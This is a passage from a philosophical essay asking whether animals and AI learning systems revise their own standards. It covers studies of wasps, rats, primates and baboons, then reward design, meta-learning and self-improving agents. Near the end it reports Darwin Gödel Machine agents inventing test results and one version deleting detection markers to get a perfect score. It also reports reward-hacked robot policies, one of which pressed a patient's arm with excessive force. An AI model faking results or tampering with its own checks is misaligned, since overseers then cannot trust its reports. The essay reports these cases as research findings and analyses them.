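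George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but found variety throughout their own observations, repeated his test around 1900. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, later tried it with wasps that hunt caterpillars, and so did Walter Teschner. Jane Brockmann included it in a five-year study of a large American species.

| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
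| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex*, some colonies | One wasp repeated her inspection 40 times, and Fabre gave up first |
| Fabre (1879) | The same species, another colony | The wasps dragged the cricket straight in, some after only a few trials |
| The Peckhams (about 1900) | One American *Sphex*, on three occasions | She broke the routine each time, after about four to seven moves |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp broke the routine |
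| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann (1985) | 31 *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for their prey, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed some wasps use the burrow to turn round, so they come out head first and can grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey stopped it from getting stuck in the tunnel. Teschner also watched a wasp working on a steep sandy slope. Her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the hole, and held it with her legs while she turned.

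So the story is a poor guide to how wasps behave. But a more accurate one would not tell us much about standard revision either, because a wasp that drags her cricket straight in has only found another way to stock her burrow. Baerends found more impressive behavior in female *Ammophila adriaansei*, which look after several nests at once. A female visits a nest without bringing a caterpillar, checks the larva and its remaining food, and adjusts her deliveries to what she finds, for the rest of that day and even the next. This is excellent epistemic maintenance. The five wasps that stopped looking for their prey had given up on one insect, but presumably not on feeding larvae.

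Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the anecdote. People can use it whether they think human minds are deeply different from insects' or only more complicated. It also plays on a human tendency to sort things automatically into agents and non-agents. The same tendency could also lead people to overestimate an animal, since one that suddenly stops repeating itself looks very much like one that has reconsidered what it was doing.

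### Food that has lost its value

An animal can also stop wanting something it used to work for. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then used lithium chloride injections to make some rats sick after the food they had worked for and others sick after the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food, so they could learn nothing new about pressing it. The rats that had been sick after the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

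Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. It shows that the rats had not been pressing merely from habit, because a habit would have continued even after the food lost its value. Adams soon found that pressing could become a habit with more training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before.

One could say that the rat has revised its standard, since it no longer treats getting that food as a success. One could equally attribute the change to its stomach. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine's work on *incentive learning* makes the second answer harder to defend, at least in that form. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested some of them after they had eaten their fill. The full rats pressed as much as hungry ones did, unless they had previously eaten those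 pellets when they were not hungry. Being full lowered the value they put on the pellets only if they had already learned, by eating some in that state, how little the pellets were worth to them then.

So the rat learns what the food is worth, but not what makes a food worth having. In 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and Claire Garner made rats ill after they ate two foods, then let them taste one again under a drug that prevents nausea. Later the rats worked harder for that food than for the other. What they learned at the second tasting evidently depended on how the food made them feel. That feeling played much the same role as the fixed limits in Ashby's homeostat.

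A change in the body alone can sometimes reverse an animal's attitude to something. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a particular metal lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink away from it. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition.

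Neither kind of change involves a reason against a standard. The rat treats nausea as evidence about the food and never questions whether nausea is a good guide. A woman taking a drug that makes her vomit can decide that feeling sick is a poor measure of whether the drug is helping her, and keep taking it. A critic would say she has only replaced a proxy, since she wanted to be well all along, but the rats in these experiments do not seem to have replaced even a proxy.

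### Knowing when to doubt

Changes in how an animal judges evidence look more promising, because rules of evidence are standards too. To make such changes, an animal might first need to be able to tell when its evidence is poor. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a peanut, while declining the test earned a guaranteed pellet, which they liked less. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, and they usually declined when Hampton had shown them no picture.

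In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal did something similar with rats. The rats heard a burst of noise and had to report whether it was short or long. A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining to answer earned three. The rats declined most often when the noise was of medium length and so hard to classify.

Critics have offered a simpler explanation of results like these, in which a rat learns only how many pellets each response tends to earn after each length of noise. After a very short noise, "short" has nearly always earned six pellets. After a middling one, "short" and "long" have each earned six about half the time, an average of three. Declining always earns three, so a slight preference for certainty is enough to favor declining. Such a rat would decline at the right moments without any sense of being unsure. Hampton's monkeys are harder to explain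 this way because they chose before they saw the test. Still, a faint memory could be a cue like any other, and the monkeys may have learned that taking the test after one seldom earned a peanut.

Apes can decline an uncertain choice and also check one they have already made. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees pick one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept it if they had not seen where the food went. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, tested what apes do after they have made a choice. As the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes, an ape looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the one with the bigger reward. The experimenters then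 turned the boxes to show another view, through lenses that could make the rewards look larger or smaller. When the second view contradicted the first, apes and five-year-old children peeked in from above before making their final choice, but three-year-olds did not.

The apes noticed that two looks at a box gave conflicting results, so they looked a third time to settle the matter. They doubted a particular view of the box but went on trusting their eyes.

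### Chimpanzees and the stone

The best-known recent study is *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025). At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, researchers hid food in one of several boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue and picked a box, then got another clue in favour of a different box and could switch. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*, the animals seemed to give the most weight to seeing food, less to hearing it rattle, and the least to traces of it. They tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker.

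Krywko (2025) reports in *The evolution of rationality* that Jan Engelmann, the study's senior author, thinks many other animals would pass this test. The later experiments were harder. In one, the chimpanzees heard a rattle in one container, saw food in a second, and got no clue about a third. When the experimenters removed the container with the visible food, the chimpanzees chose the one that had rattled, so they had evidently remembered the weaker clue. In another, the experimenters repeated the same rattle, and the chimpanzees gave it no more weight than the first time.

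The last experiment introduced what philosophers call an *undermining defeater*, information that weakens the evidence for a belief without supporting any particular alternative. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter took a stone out of that box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract that covers this work and a follow-up, reports that in control trials the experimenter instead took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzees saw what looked like an apple behind blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, *p* < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between sound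 and sight.

Reports of the sample sizes do not quite agree. The abstract gives 15 chimpanzees for the first two experiments and 22 for the one with the stone, while Krywko says that 20 took part in all five experiments. He also says that they followed the evidence in about 80% of cases and that about 18 of the 20 showed the expected pattern. Either way, the samples are small and come from a single sanctuary, though the effects are large.

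The main dispute is about what mental processes the chimpanzees used. Melis and Monsó, in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish *unreflective* from *reflective* responsiveness to reasons for belief, and argue that many animals are clearly capable of the unreflective kind. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* gives the example of an amoeba following chemical signals to food. Engelmann told the magazine that it is very hard to explain what the chimpanzees did without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agreed but is agnostic about what they reflect on. The magazine raises the possibility that they think mainly in pictures.

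If they do, a less demanding explanation is possible. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle might picture an apple rolling in the box. When the stone comes out, it pictures a stone rolling instead and no longer has a reason to expect an apple. A leaf would not change the picture, because leaves do not rattle. A second rattle would not change it either, because it would be the same apple rolling again. Such a chimpanzee would have revised a belief for a good reason by thinking about boxes and stones, without needing to think about evidence.

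Even if the chimpanzees were reflecting on their evidence, they did not change how they judged it. The stone showed that one rattle was misleading, but not that rattles in general are a bad sign of food. Similarly, the pilot in thin air has reason to distrust one sum but not arithmetic. The chimpanzees apparently kept treating rattles as a sign of food. The experiment depended on this, since each trial of this kind began with a chimpanzee choosing a box because it rattled.

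*Nonverbal Rationality?* comes closer to testing whether an animal changes how much weight it gives to a whole source of evidence. Dogs, pigs and two-year-old children watched people indicate where a reward was by crouching, lifting something or making a sound. One person was always right, while the other's signals were unrelated to the reward's location and so were right only half the time. An animal that kept track of this could stop following the second person while still trusting the first. But all three groups responded to the unreliability unselectively, though to different degrees. Even a clear success would have raised the usual question, because a dog that stopped trusting someone whose signals led to empty boxes would be judging him by whether it got fed.

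It is also unclear how much apes learn from disagreement. In O'Madagain's second experiment, a partner pointed to the box that the subject had not chosen. Children of both ages tended to check before making their final choice, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. The 2026 abstract reports a different result from an experiment in which a competitor made the opposite choice. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The difference was just barely significant (*p* = .043), so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, chimpanzees can defer to someone who is better informed. They still have no way to ask why another disagrees with them. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the 2025 study, told Scientific American that only humans "give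 and ask for reasons".

### Eating what the neighbours eat

Animals that move between groups can find that the new group does things differently. *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, 2013) reports an experiment on wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. There were four groups of 24 to 44 monkeys, 109 in all, according to Live Science's *Everybody's Doing It*. The researchers offered each group pink and blue maize and made one colour taste bitter, so some groups learned to eat pink and others blue. Months later the researchers offered both colours again, with neither made bitter.

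University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4* reports that 26 of 27 infants that had just started on solid food first ate the colour their mothers preferred. Males leave their group when they grow up, and some moved from a pink group to a blue one or the reverse. It also reports that all but one of these males switched to the local colour, although their old groups had avoided it. University of St Andrews' *Culture vultures* adds that the exception was the top-ranking male in his new group.

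A male who switches has abandoned a preference that he had good grounds for. But he may only be treating what the locals eat as evidence, as a traveller does when he orders what the people at the next table are having. He still wants food that tastes good and will not harm him, and the local monkeys probably know which food that is. On this reading, colour was a proxy for good food and the switch was epistemic maintenance. Or he may want to fit in, in which case he has again found a new way to get something he already wanted. The top-ranking male may have had less need to fit in, but one monkey is weak evidence for this.

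Immigrants can introduce new behaviour as well as conform. *Role of immigrant males and muzzle contacts* reports an experiment in which researchers gave five groups of wild vervets a new food that needed some processing. In two groups an immigrant male was the first to work out how to eat it, and in another it was an infant. In the remaining two, immigrant males had brought the knowledge from their previous groups. So a vervet can do something that none of its neighbours does, but here that was a new way of getting food rather than a revision of a standard.

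### A gentler troop of baboons

Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, describe a more far-reaching change. In the early 1980s the more aggressive males of a Kenyan troop, the Forest Troop, began raiding a tourist lodge's rubbish pit, where they had to compete with another troop for the food. In 1983 infected meat in the pit caused an outbreak of tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed all the Forest Troop males that fed there, who made up 46% of the troop's adult males, but no other members of the troop. The survivors were unusually peaceable.

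Male baboons leave home at adolescence and join other troops. By 1993 the males that had survived the outbreak were gone, and every adult male in the Forest Troop had joined from elsewhere since 1986, yet the troop was still unusual. Sapolsky and Share compared it with a troop about 50 km away and with its own records from before the outbreak. In both, around 80% of the encounters in which one male gave way to another involved males more than two ranks apart, which usually means a high-ranking male was bullying a low-ranking one. In the Forest Troop the share was significantly smaller. Its males were about as aggressive overall, but they picked on others close to their own rank and attacked females less. They also spent more time grooming with females, and the low-ranking males no longer had raised levels of stress hormones.

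To find out how newcomers picked this up, Sapolsky and Share compared five young males who joined the Forest Troop with 12 who joined the comparison troops. The residents didn't seem to be teaching them. In the 20 minutes after a newcomer was aggressive, resident males were no more likely to attack him, and in the 20 minutes after he was friendly, females were no friendlier to him. But females in the Forest Troop groomed newcomers much sooner and sat near them more often than females in the comparison troops did, whatever the newcomers did. Sapolsky and Share think that the newcomers either copied the residents or calmed down in friendlier company.

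Sapolsky and Share also considered whether the troop was calm only because it had twice as many females as males. In five earlier studies, troops with a similar imbalance looked more like ordinary troops, which counts against this explanation. But five newcomers is a very small sample, and the researchers say their evidence about how the style spreads is not conclusive.

The troop's way of life changed because most of the baboons who kept up the old one had died. The change could have happened in 1983, and lasted, without any baboon finding anything wrong with bullying. A newcomer who becomes gentler because females groom him is like a man who stops shouting when he moves to a quieter office. The man may become more pleasant to work with without ever asking himself whether he should have shouted.

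Other primates can adopt a new social style quickly. Sapolsky and Share cite young rhesus monkeys that became more conciliatory after living with a more conciliatory species. They also mention that when experimenters moved female baboons between two species with different social structures, the females adopted the new structure within hours, which seems too fast for them to have thought it over.

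### Do animals have norms?

Vervets and baboons may not have had shared standards to change, since a shared pattern might be no more than what most members of a group happen to do. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra think researchers have made the test for norms in animals too strict. Many had looked for particular signs, such as punishment by bystanders or a grasp of what "we" do around here. Andrews and Westra suggest that researchers first look for *normative regularities*, patterns of conformity that a community socially maintains, and only then ask what psychology sustains a given pattern. They point out that people also follow norms for very different reasons, including habit, fear and conviction.

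The ČT24 news report *Nové poznatky o lidoopech narušují představu o výjimečnosti lidské mysli*, in Czech, gives some of Andrews's examples. In one chimpanzee community, biting a leaf is an invitation to play, and in another it signals an interest in mating. A chimpanzee that changes groups therefore has to learn new customs, much like a person abroad.

Sceptics reply that simpler motives could explain what chimpanzees do. Laura Schlingloff and Richard Moore argued in 2017 that, for this reason, the evidence did not yet show that chimpanzees conform to social norms. Experiments on theft give this view some support. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees take food away from a thief. Dominant chimpanzees did so when the thief had robbed them, but not when it had robbed another chimpanzee. Chimpanzees that respond only to their own losses do not obviously have a norm against stealing.

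Anthropology & Primatology's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) describes a later experiment with the chimpanzees of Ngamba Island. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple from whoever was eating from it. The newsletter presents the lower rate for friends as a challenge to the view that only fear of retaliation holds chimpanzees back. That may be right, but a gap of nine percentage points looks more like affection than a rule, since the chimpanzees still stole from friends most of the time.

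The vervets arguably have a normative regularity by Andrews and Westra's definition, because newcomers and infants maintain the local preference by adopting it from others. The case for the baboons is weaker. Their style depends on the baboons around them, so it is socially maintained in a sense, but Sapolsky and Share looked for any response to those who departed from it and found none. If the others don't mind when a newcomer is aggressive, it is hard to say that he has violated the troop's standards rather than just behaved unusually.

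Even if both groups have norms, a vervet that adopts a new group's norm has not criticised its old one by doing so. Korsgaard would say that a vervet cannot step back and ask whether it ought to follow a norm. The experiment does not test that claim, because a monkey that had asked this and one that simply copied the locals would both have eaten the blue maize.

Better evidence would be an animal that gave up a practice while those around it kept it. The usual candidate is Imo, a young Japanese macaque who began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in 1953, when no other macaque on her island did. Many of the others later took it up. But Imo had presumably always disliked sand, so she improved on her neighbours' methods without changing their aims, as did the vervets that worked out how to eat a new food.

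An experiment published in 1964 by Jules Masserman and colleagues is more like what happened to the birdwatcher at the hedge. They taught rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling two chains, then wired one chain so that it also gave a painful shock to another monkey in plain view. Most monkeys came to avoid that chain. Two stopped pulling either chain, one for five days and the other for 12, and went hungry. Perhaps they cared about the other monkey, or perhaps they only found its distress unpleasant to watch, but either way something weighed against their hunger.

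But the monkeys presumably liked the food as much as before, and only the consequences of taking it had become worse. The birdwatcher went further, because she stopped counting even on empty marshes where her counting disturbed nothing. If a monkey kept avoiding the food after the shocks had ended, that alone would not show that it had revised a standard as she did, since rats also keep avoiding food that once made them ill. An experimenter might borrow the idea of the stone from the chimpanzee study and let the monkey discover that the other animal had never felt any pain, though it would be hard to get a monkey to believe this. A learned disgust would probably survive the discovery, whereas a judgement based on the other monkey's pain should not.

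## Do learning machines revise their standards?

Experimenters have to infer a monkey's standards from what it does, but engineers usually write down a learning machine's standard before they switch it on. That makes it easier to check a claim that a machine has improved its own goals, rewards or code. Four questions are enough for most cases:

1. What changes?
2. What makes the change?
3. What is the change scored against?
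4. Who fixed that score?

The hospital's screening program adjusts its cut-off to improve its accuracy, a measure the engineers chose. Since about 2009, researchers have handed more and more of the engineers' work to machines, so in newer systems it is less obvious what changes, what changes it, how the result is scored, and who chose the score. Systems that write their own rewards or edit their own code are the most likely counterexamples to Kahl's claim that today's AI systems do not revise their standards.

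### Where the reward comes from

Many of these systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward is just a number that the program receives after each action. According to Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, the program should choose its actions to maximise the expected value of

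Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each R is a reward, and γ, the *discount rate*, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program can choose between 3 points on its next move and 10 points 20 moves after that. If γ is 0.9, the 10 points are worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, so the program should take the 3 points. If γ is 0.99, the 10 points are worth about 8.2, so it should wait.

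A program learning chess might get a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. As it plays, it learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each position. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached championship level by playing against itself, without human-designed input, and developed a complex way of evaluating the game. AlphaZero learned for itself what makes a position good, but it was given the standard for a good result, and checkmate counted as a win throughout its training.

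In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, even when the same machine runs the agent and computes the reward. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may know exactly how the reward works and still fail at the task, as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. Putting the reward beyond the agent's control comes close to making Kahl's L ∉ O(S) part of the definition of an agent.

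But the definition cannot settle the question by itself, because Sutton and Barto apply the same rule to animals and people. They count rewards computed inside the body as external to the agent. The agent is then only a part of the birdwatcher, and whatever in her brain made the sight at the hedge unpleasant belongs to that agent's environment. Under this formalism, she would therefore count as maximising a reward she cannot change, whether or not she has revised a standard. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, so a larger system might choose the rewards that its smaller parts pursue.

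According to the *reward hypothesis*, all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the implicit assumptions that the field should reconsider. If the hypothesis is false, a system could have goals, and perhaps revise them, without the change appearing in any reward function.

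### Searching for a reward

The designer of a learning agent has to choose its reward, and the obvious choice is not always the best. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated this choice as a search problem. The designer writes a *fitness function* that measures what she wants. An outer search then trains an agent on each of many reward functions and keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on the fitness function.

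In one of their experiments, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the time it spends not being hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The best reward functions also rewarded it for not being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards its fitness. A creature rewarded only for eating would learn more slowly that it needs to drink first. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes the original method as an exhaustive search over the numbers in a reward function. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) has the machine learn those numbers gradually instead, to maximise the reward from outside over an agent's whole lifetime.

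The creature pursues water for its own sake, and in that sense it has a standard that nobody wrote. But it did not adopt that standard either. The standard came from the outer search, just as the duck's came from evolution.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how badly such an inheritance can serve an agent when its surroundings change. The agents explore small grid worlds with keys and doors. Each has four needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and work doors or boxes. A need is a number *h* between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, and some needs grow back after the agent relieves them. The drive is the sum of *wh*² over the four needs, where *w* is a need's weight, and the agent gets an extra reward whenever the drive falls. Completely relieving a need of weight 1 at the start would give the agent an extra reward of 0.5², or 0.25.

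A search over the weights and the rates of relief and regrowth found drives that helped agents learn, even on a harder task not used in the search. Only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve that task reliably, but agents without the drives did worse. Metoyer then retrained agents with the same drives on one of the original tasks and added a free action that set every need to zero, which gave the agent all the available drive reward at once. Average success during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than for agents with no drives.

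This was a disaster by the fitness measure that had selected the drives, but the search was over, so nothing was still comparing the drives with that measure. A second search with the button present might have found better drives, but then the search would have made the correction, and the agents would only have inherited it.

### Changing one's own settings

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, moved this kind of correction into the learner's own lifetime. Their program adjusts its discount rate, and a setting for how far it relies on its own estimates of later rewards, while it is still learning to play. It repeats three steps:

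1. It updates its way of playing from a stretch of experience, using its current settings η.
2. It tests the updated version on a later stretch of play, using fixed reference settings η′.
3. It calculates how a small change in η would have affected the result of the test, and moves η in the direction that would have improved it.

If J′ is the penalty on the test and β is a small step size, the third step is

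η ← η − β ∂J′/∂η

Xu and colleagues' method set a record on 57 Atari video games. They write that "our agent asks itself the question, 'which return results in the best performance?'"

This looks like a better candidate for revision than the thirsty creature. Changing γ changes the scoring rule, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 reversed the ranking of 3 points now and 10 points later, and the program makes the change itself in response to evidence. However, "best performance" is defined by η′, which never changes. The program is like a student who plans only as far as tonight because she has found that she finishes her essays sooner that way. The paper notes that short-sighted settings often help early in learning, even on problems where people ultimately want a long-sighted program.

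Other researchers soon let machines supply more than a few settings. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network takes the rewards, the discounts and the agent's estimates as input and outputs the objective that the agent learns from. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes a learning rule that a machine discovered on toy problems, including a substitute for the usual estimates of future reward. The rule later did reasonably well on Atari games.

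### A learning rule that nobody wrote

The strongest result of this kind so far is DiscoRL, a learning rule that matches or outperforms the best hand-made rules on several difficult benchmarks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind report it in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

A learning program needs a *loss function*, a formula that measures how far its predictions and choices are from what they should be, and it learns by reducing the loss. Engineers normally write this formula, but in DiscoRL a neural network called the *meta-network* provides it. The meta-network started with random connections, so at first its agents learned nothing useful from it.

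The team had a large population of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment and all from the same meta-network. They estimated the agents' performance, calculated which changes to the meta-network would have improved it, and made those changes. The agents also produced some predictions with no assigned meaning, so that training could determine how the meta-network used them. The meta-network did come to use them, and some came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how uncertain the agent's choice of action would soon be.

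The team discovered a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then tried it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in the discovery. They then added both collections to the training and got Disco103. They tested the two versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, and found that the discovery process improved with more games and more varied ones. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, discovering Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips for 60 hours.

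A loss function is an objective function, and a machine wrote the one these agents use to correct themselves. But the agents' performance was their reward in the games, which game designers and researchers had set. If the meta-network had begun teaching its agents to ignore the score, they would have scored badly, and the next adjustment would have pushed the meta-network back toward raising the score.

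The problem remains wherever we draw the boundary of the system. If the system is a single agent, something outside it changed its loss function, as the engineers might change the screening program's scoring rule. If the system is the whole population together with the meta-network, the change came from within, but the system could not change the reward that determined whether the change was an improvement.

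The rule also stops changing once discovery ends. *GREMLIN* freezes each rule, then tests it by training new agents. It uses randomly generated environments, so nobody has to pick its tasks one by one, but it still devotes about a fifth of its training experience to measuring how well agents perform.

Those agents then have to keep using the rule. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), agents learned a simple game called Catch, and then the experimenters moved the reward or reversed the controls. A version of the rule without its auxiliary part recovered faster than the full rule on a small grid but did much worse on a larger one. With either version, recovering meant learning to collect the reward wherever it now was. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning. Retuning its settings made almost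 no difference, and the paper concludes that its distinctive behaviour with such partners comes from the rule itself. An agent that learns by Disco103 inherits these tendencies much as the birdwatcher inherited her father's list, but it cannot give them up.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions as code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the aim in the same form as the optimal reward problem: to find the reward function that, when used in training, produces the agent that does best on a fitness function. A user may supply the fitness function, or the system may determine it automatically.

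*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these methods. One of them, Eureka, was used to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and the system trained a program on each. The best program pressed the button 89% of the time, and the worst never did. The language model then received data on how the parts of the best reward function had behaved during training, and wrote a revised version.

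This is much more like what the hospital board did, since the model gets evidence about how a rule has worked and rewrites the rule in terms people can read. But Eureka ranks the eight rewards partly by the benchmark's own score, which the language model cannot edit. Other methods replace that score with a second model's rating, based on pictures of the robot, of how far it has completed the task. Somebody still has to specify the task for the second model. The revisions also become narrower over time. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

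Sometimes the benchmark's score needs revising. Two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and they judged all 9 unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

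The study had only two raters, but no one needs a larger study to object to the scratching. Within the loop of writing, training and scoring, the robot succeeded because it scored well, just as flagging nobody succeeded with 99% accuracy. The people who objected were looking at something other than the score. A second model judging from pictures might also have missed the problem, because force is hard to see. On the care tasks, even human ratings of whether the robot had done its job agreed only weakly with the benchmark.

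### Models that mark their own work

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a language model mark its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each question, marked each out of five, and was then trained to favour its highest-marked answers over its lowest. The retrained model then repeated the process. Over two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, rose from about 10% to about 20%. Its marks also came to agree more closely with people's rankings of the same answers.

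Because the same network wrote the answers and marked them, training it to write better also changed how it marked, though the researchers' marking instructions stayed the same. The answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Longer answers may have been better, or the model may have increasingly rewarded length itself. The training loop included no way to distinguish these explanations, so any change in the model's standard would have been drift.

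More recent systems also revise the criteria used for scoring. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model called DR Tulu (2025) to write long research reports, and scored its reports using *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good report should meet. During training, another language model compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria that distinguish them. If DR Tulu has started padding some reports with quotations, the other model can add a criterion against padding. The system keeps the new criteria on which the reports differ most.

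Adding a criterion against padding is a sensible response once reports have begun to include it. The rule for keeping criteria is less like revision, because a criterion can be dropped merely because it no longer distinguishes one report from another. A teacher might likewise stop marking spelling once the whole class can spell, while still thinking that spelling matters. The model that writes the reports also has to meet criteria that a different language model writes and keeps changing.

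### Code that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits its own program. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a machine that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change beneficial. Such proofs are almost never available, so the new machine runs tests instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model inside a program that lets it read and change files. The agent proposes and makes a change to that program. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and, if it still works, adds it to an archive from which later versions can be built.

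After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems the team took from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. The first version had solved 20%. On another collection, Polyglot, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, among other things. They did not change their underlying language model, the benchmarks, or the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further.

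The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and produced fake records of the results. The researchers tried using the machine to fix this. They put special markers in the records to detect invented results, and gave new versions higher scores the fewer invented results the check found. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers. This was the same trick as writing "100%" into the screening program's results file. The agent had rewritten part of the apparatus that evaluated it, but it had not taken charge of a standard, because it went on inventing results that the check could no longer detect.

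| System | What changes | What makes the change | What it is scored against | Who fixed that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward search | The agent's reward | An outer search | A fitness function | Researchers |
| Meta-gradients | The discount rate and a related setting | The learner | Performance at reference settings | Researchers |
| DiscoRL | The learning rule | Training of the meta-network | Rewards in the games | Game designers and researchers |
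| Eureka | Reward code | A language model | A benchmark's score | The benchmark's designers |
| Self-rewarding model | Its answers and its marking | Its own training | A five-point mark scheme | Researchers |
| Evolving rubrics | The criteria | A second language model | How far reports differ on them | Researchers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The agent | Programming benchmarks | The benchmarks' designers |

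People fixed every score in this table, but that alone does not show that Kahl is right, since other people fixed most of the birdwatcher's standards too. It matters more that each score is definite and continues to determine which changes survive, and that nothing in the system can count against it. These systems are more elaborate than Ashby's homeostat, but they have the same kind of fixed limit.

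### The leaflet

A language model working on a task is a harder case for Kahl. Suppose the hospital asks one to write a leaflet for people whose blood test was positive, and to list its criteria first. The model writes that the sentences should be short and that there should be no numbers, because numbers put readers off. Its first draft meets both criteria. After rereading the draft, the model notes that 40 of every 49 recipients will be healthy, and that the draft will leave most of them believing they are ill. It replaces the ban on numbers with a criterion that readers should learn how likely they are to have the disease, and writes a new draft explaining that fewer than one in five people with this result have it.

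The model appears to have done what the board did. Its old criterion favoured a bad leaflet, that was its stated reason for dropping the criterion, and the new criterion ranks the drafts differently.

Kahl holds that current architectures do not let a system take part in shaping its standards. The obvious reason to think so is that the company that built the model chose its training score. But in ordinary use the training is over, and no score adjusts the model while it writes. The training score helps explain why the model criticises its drafts, but the leaflet doesn't have to satisfy that score. Similarly, natural selection helps explain why the birdwatcher could feel for an exhausted bird, but she was not trying to have more descendants when she stopped counting.

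A critic could instead argue from the hospital's request that the ban on numbers was only a proxy for a helpful leaflet, and he may well be right. But that request is about as vague as caring about birds, and it does not settle whether it is better for a reader to be calm or to know her chances.

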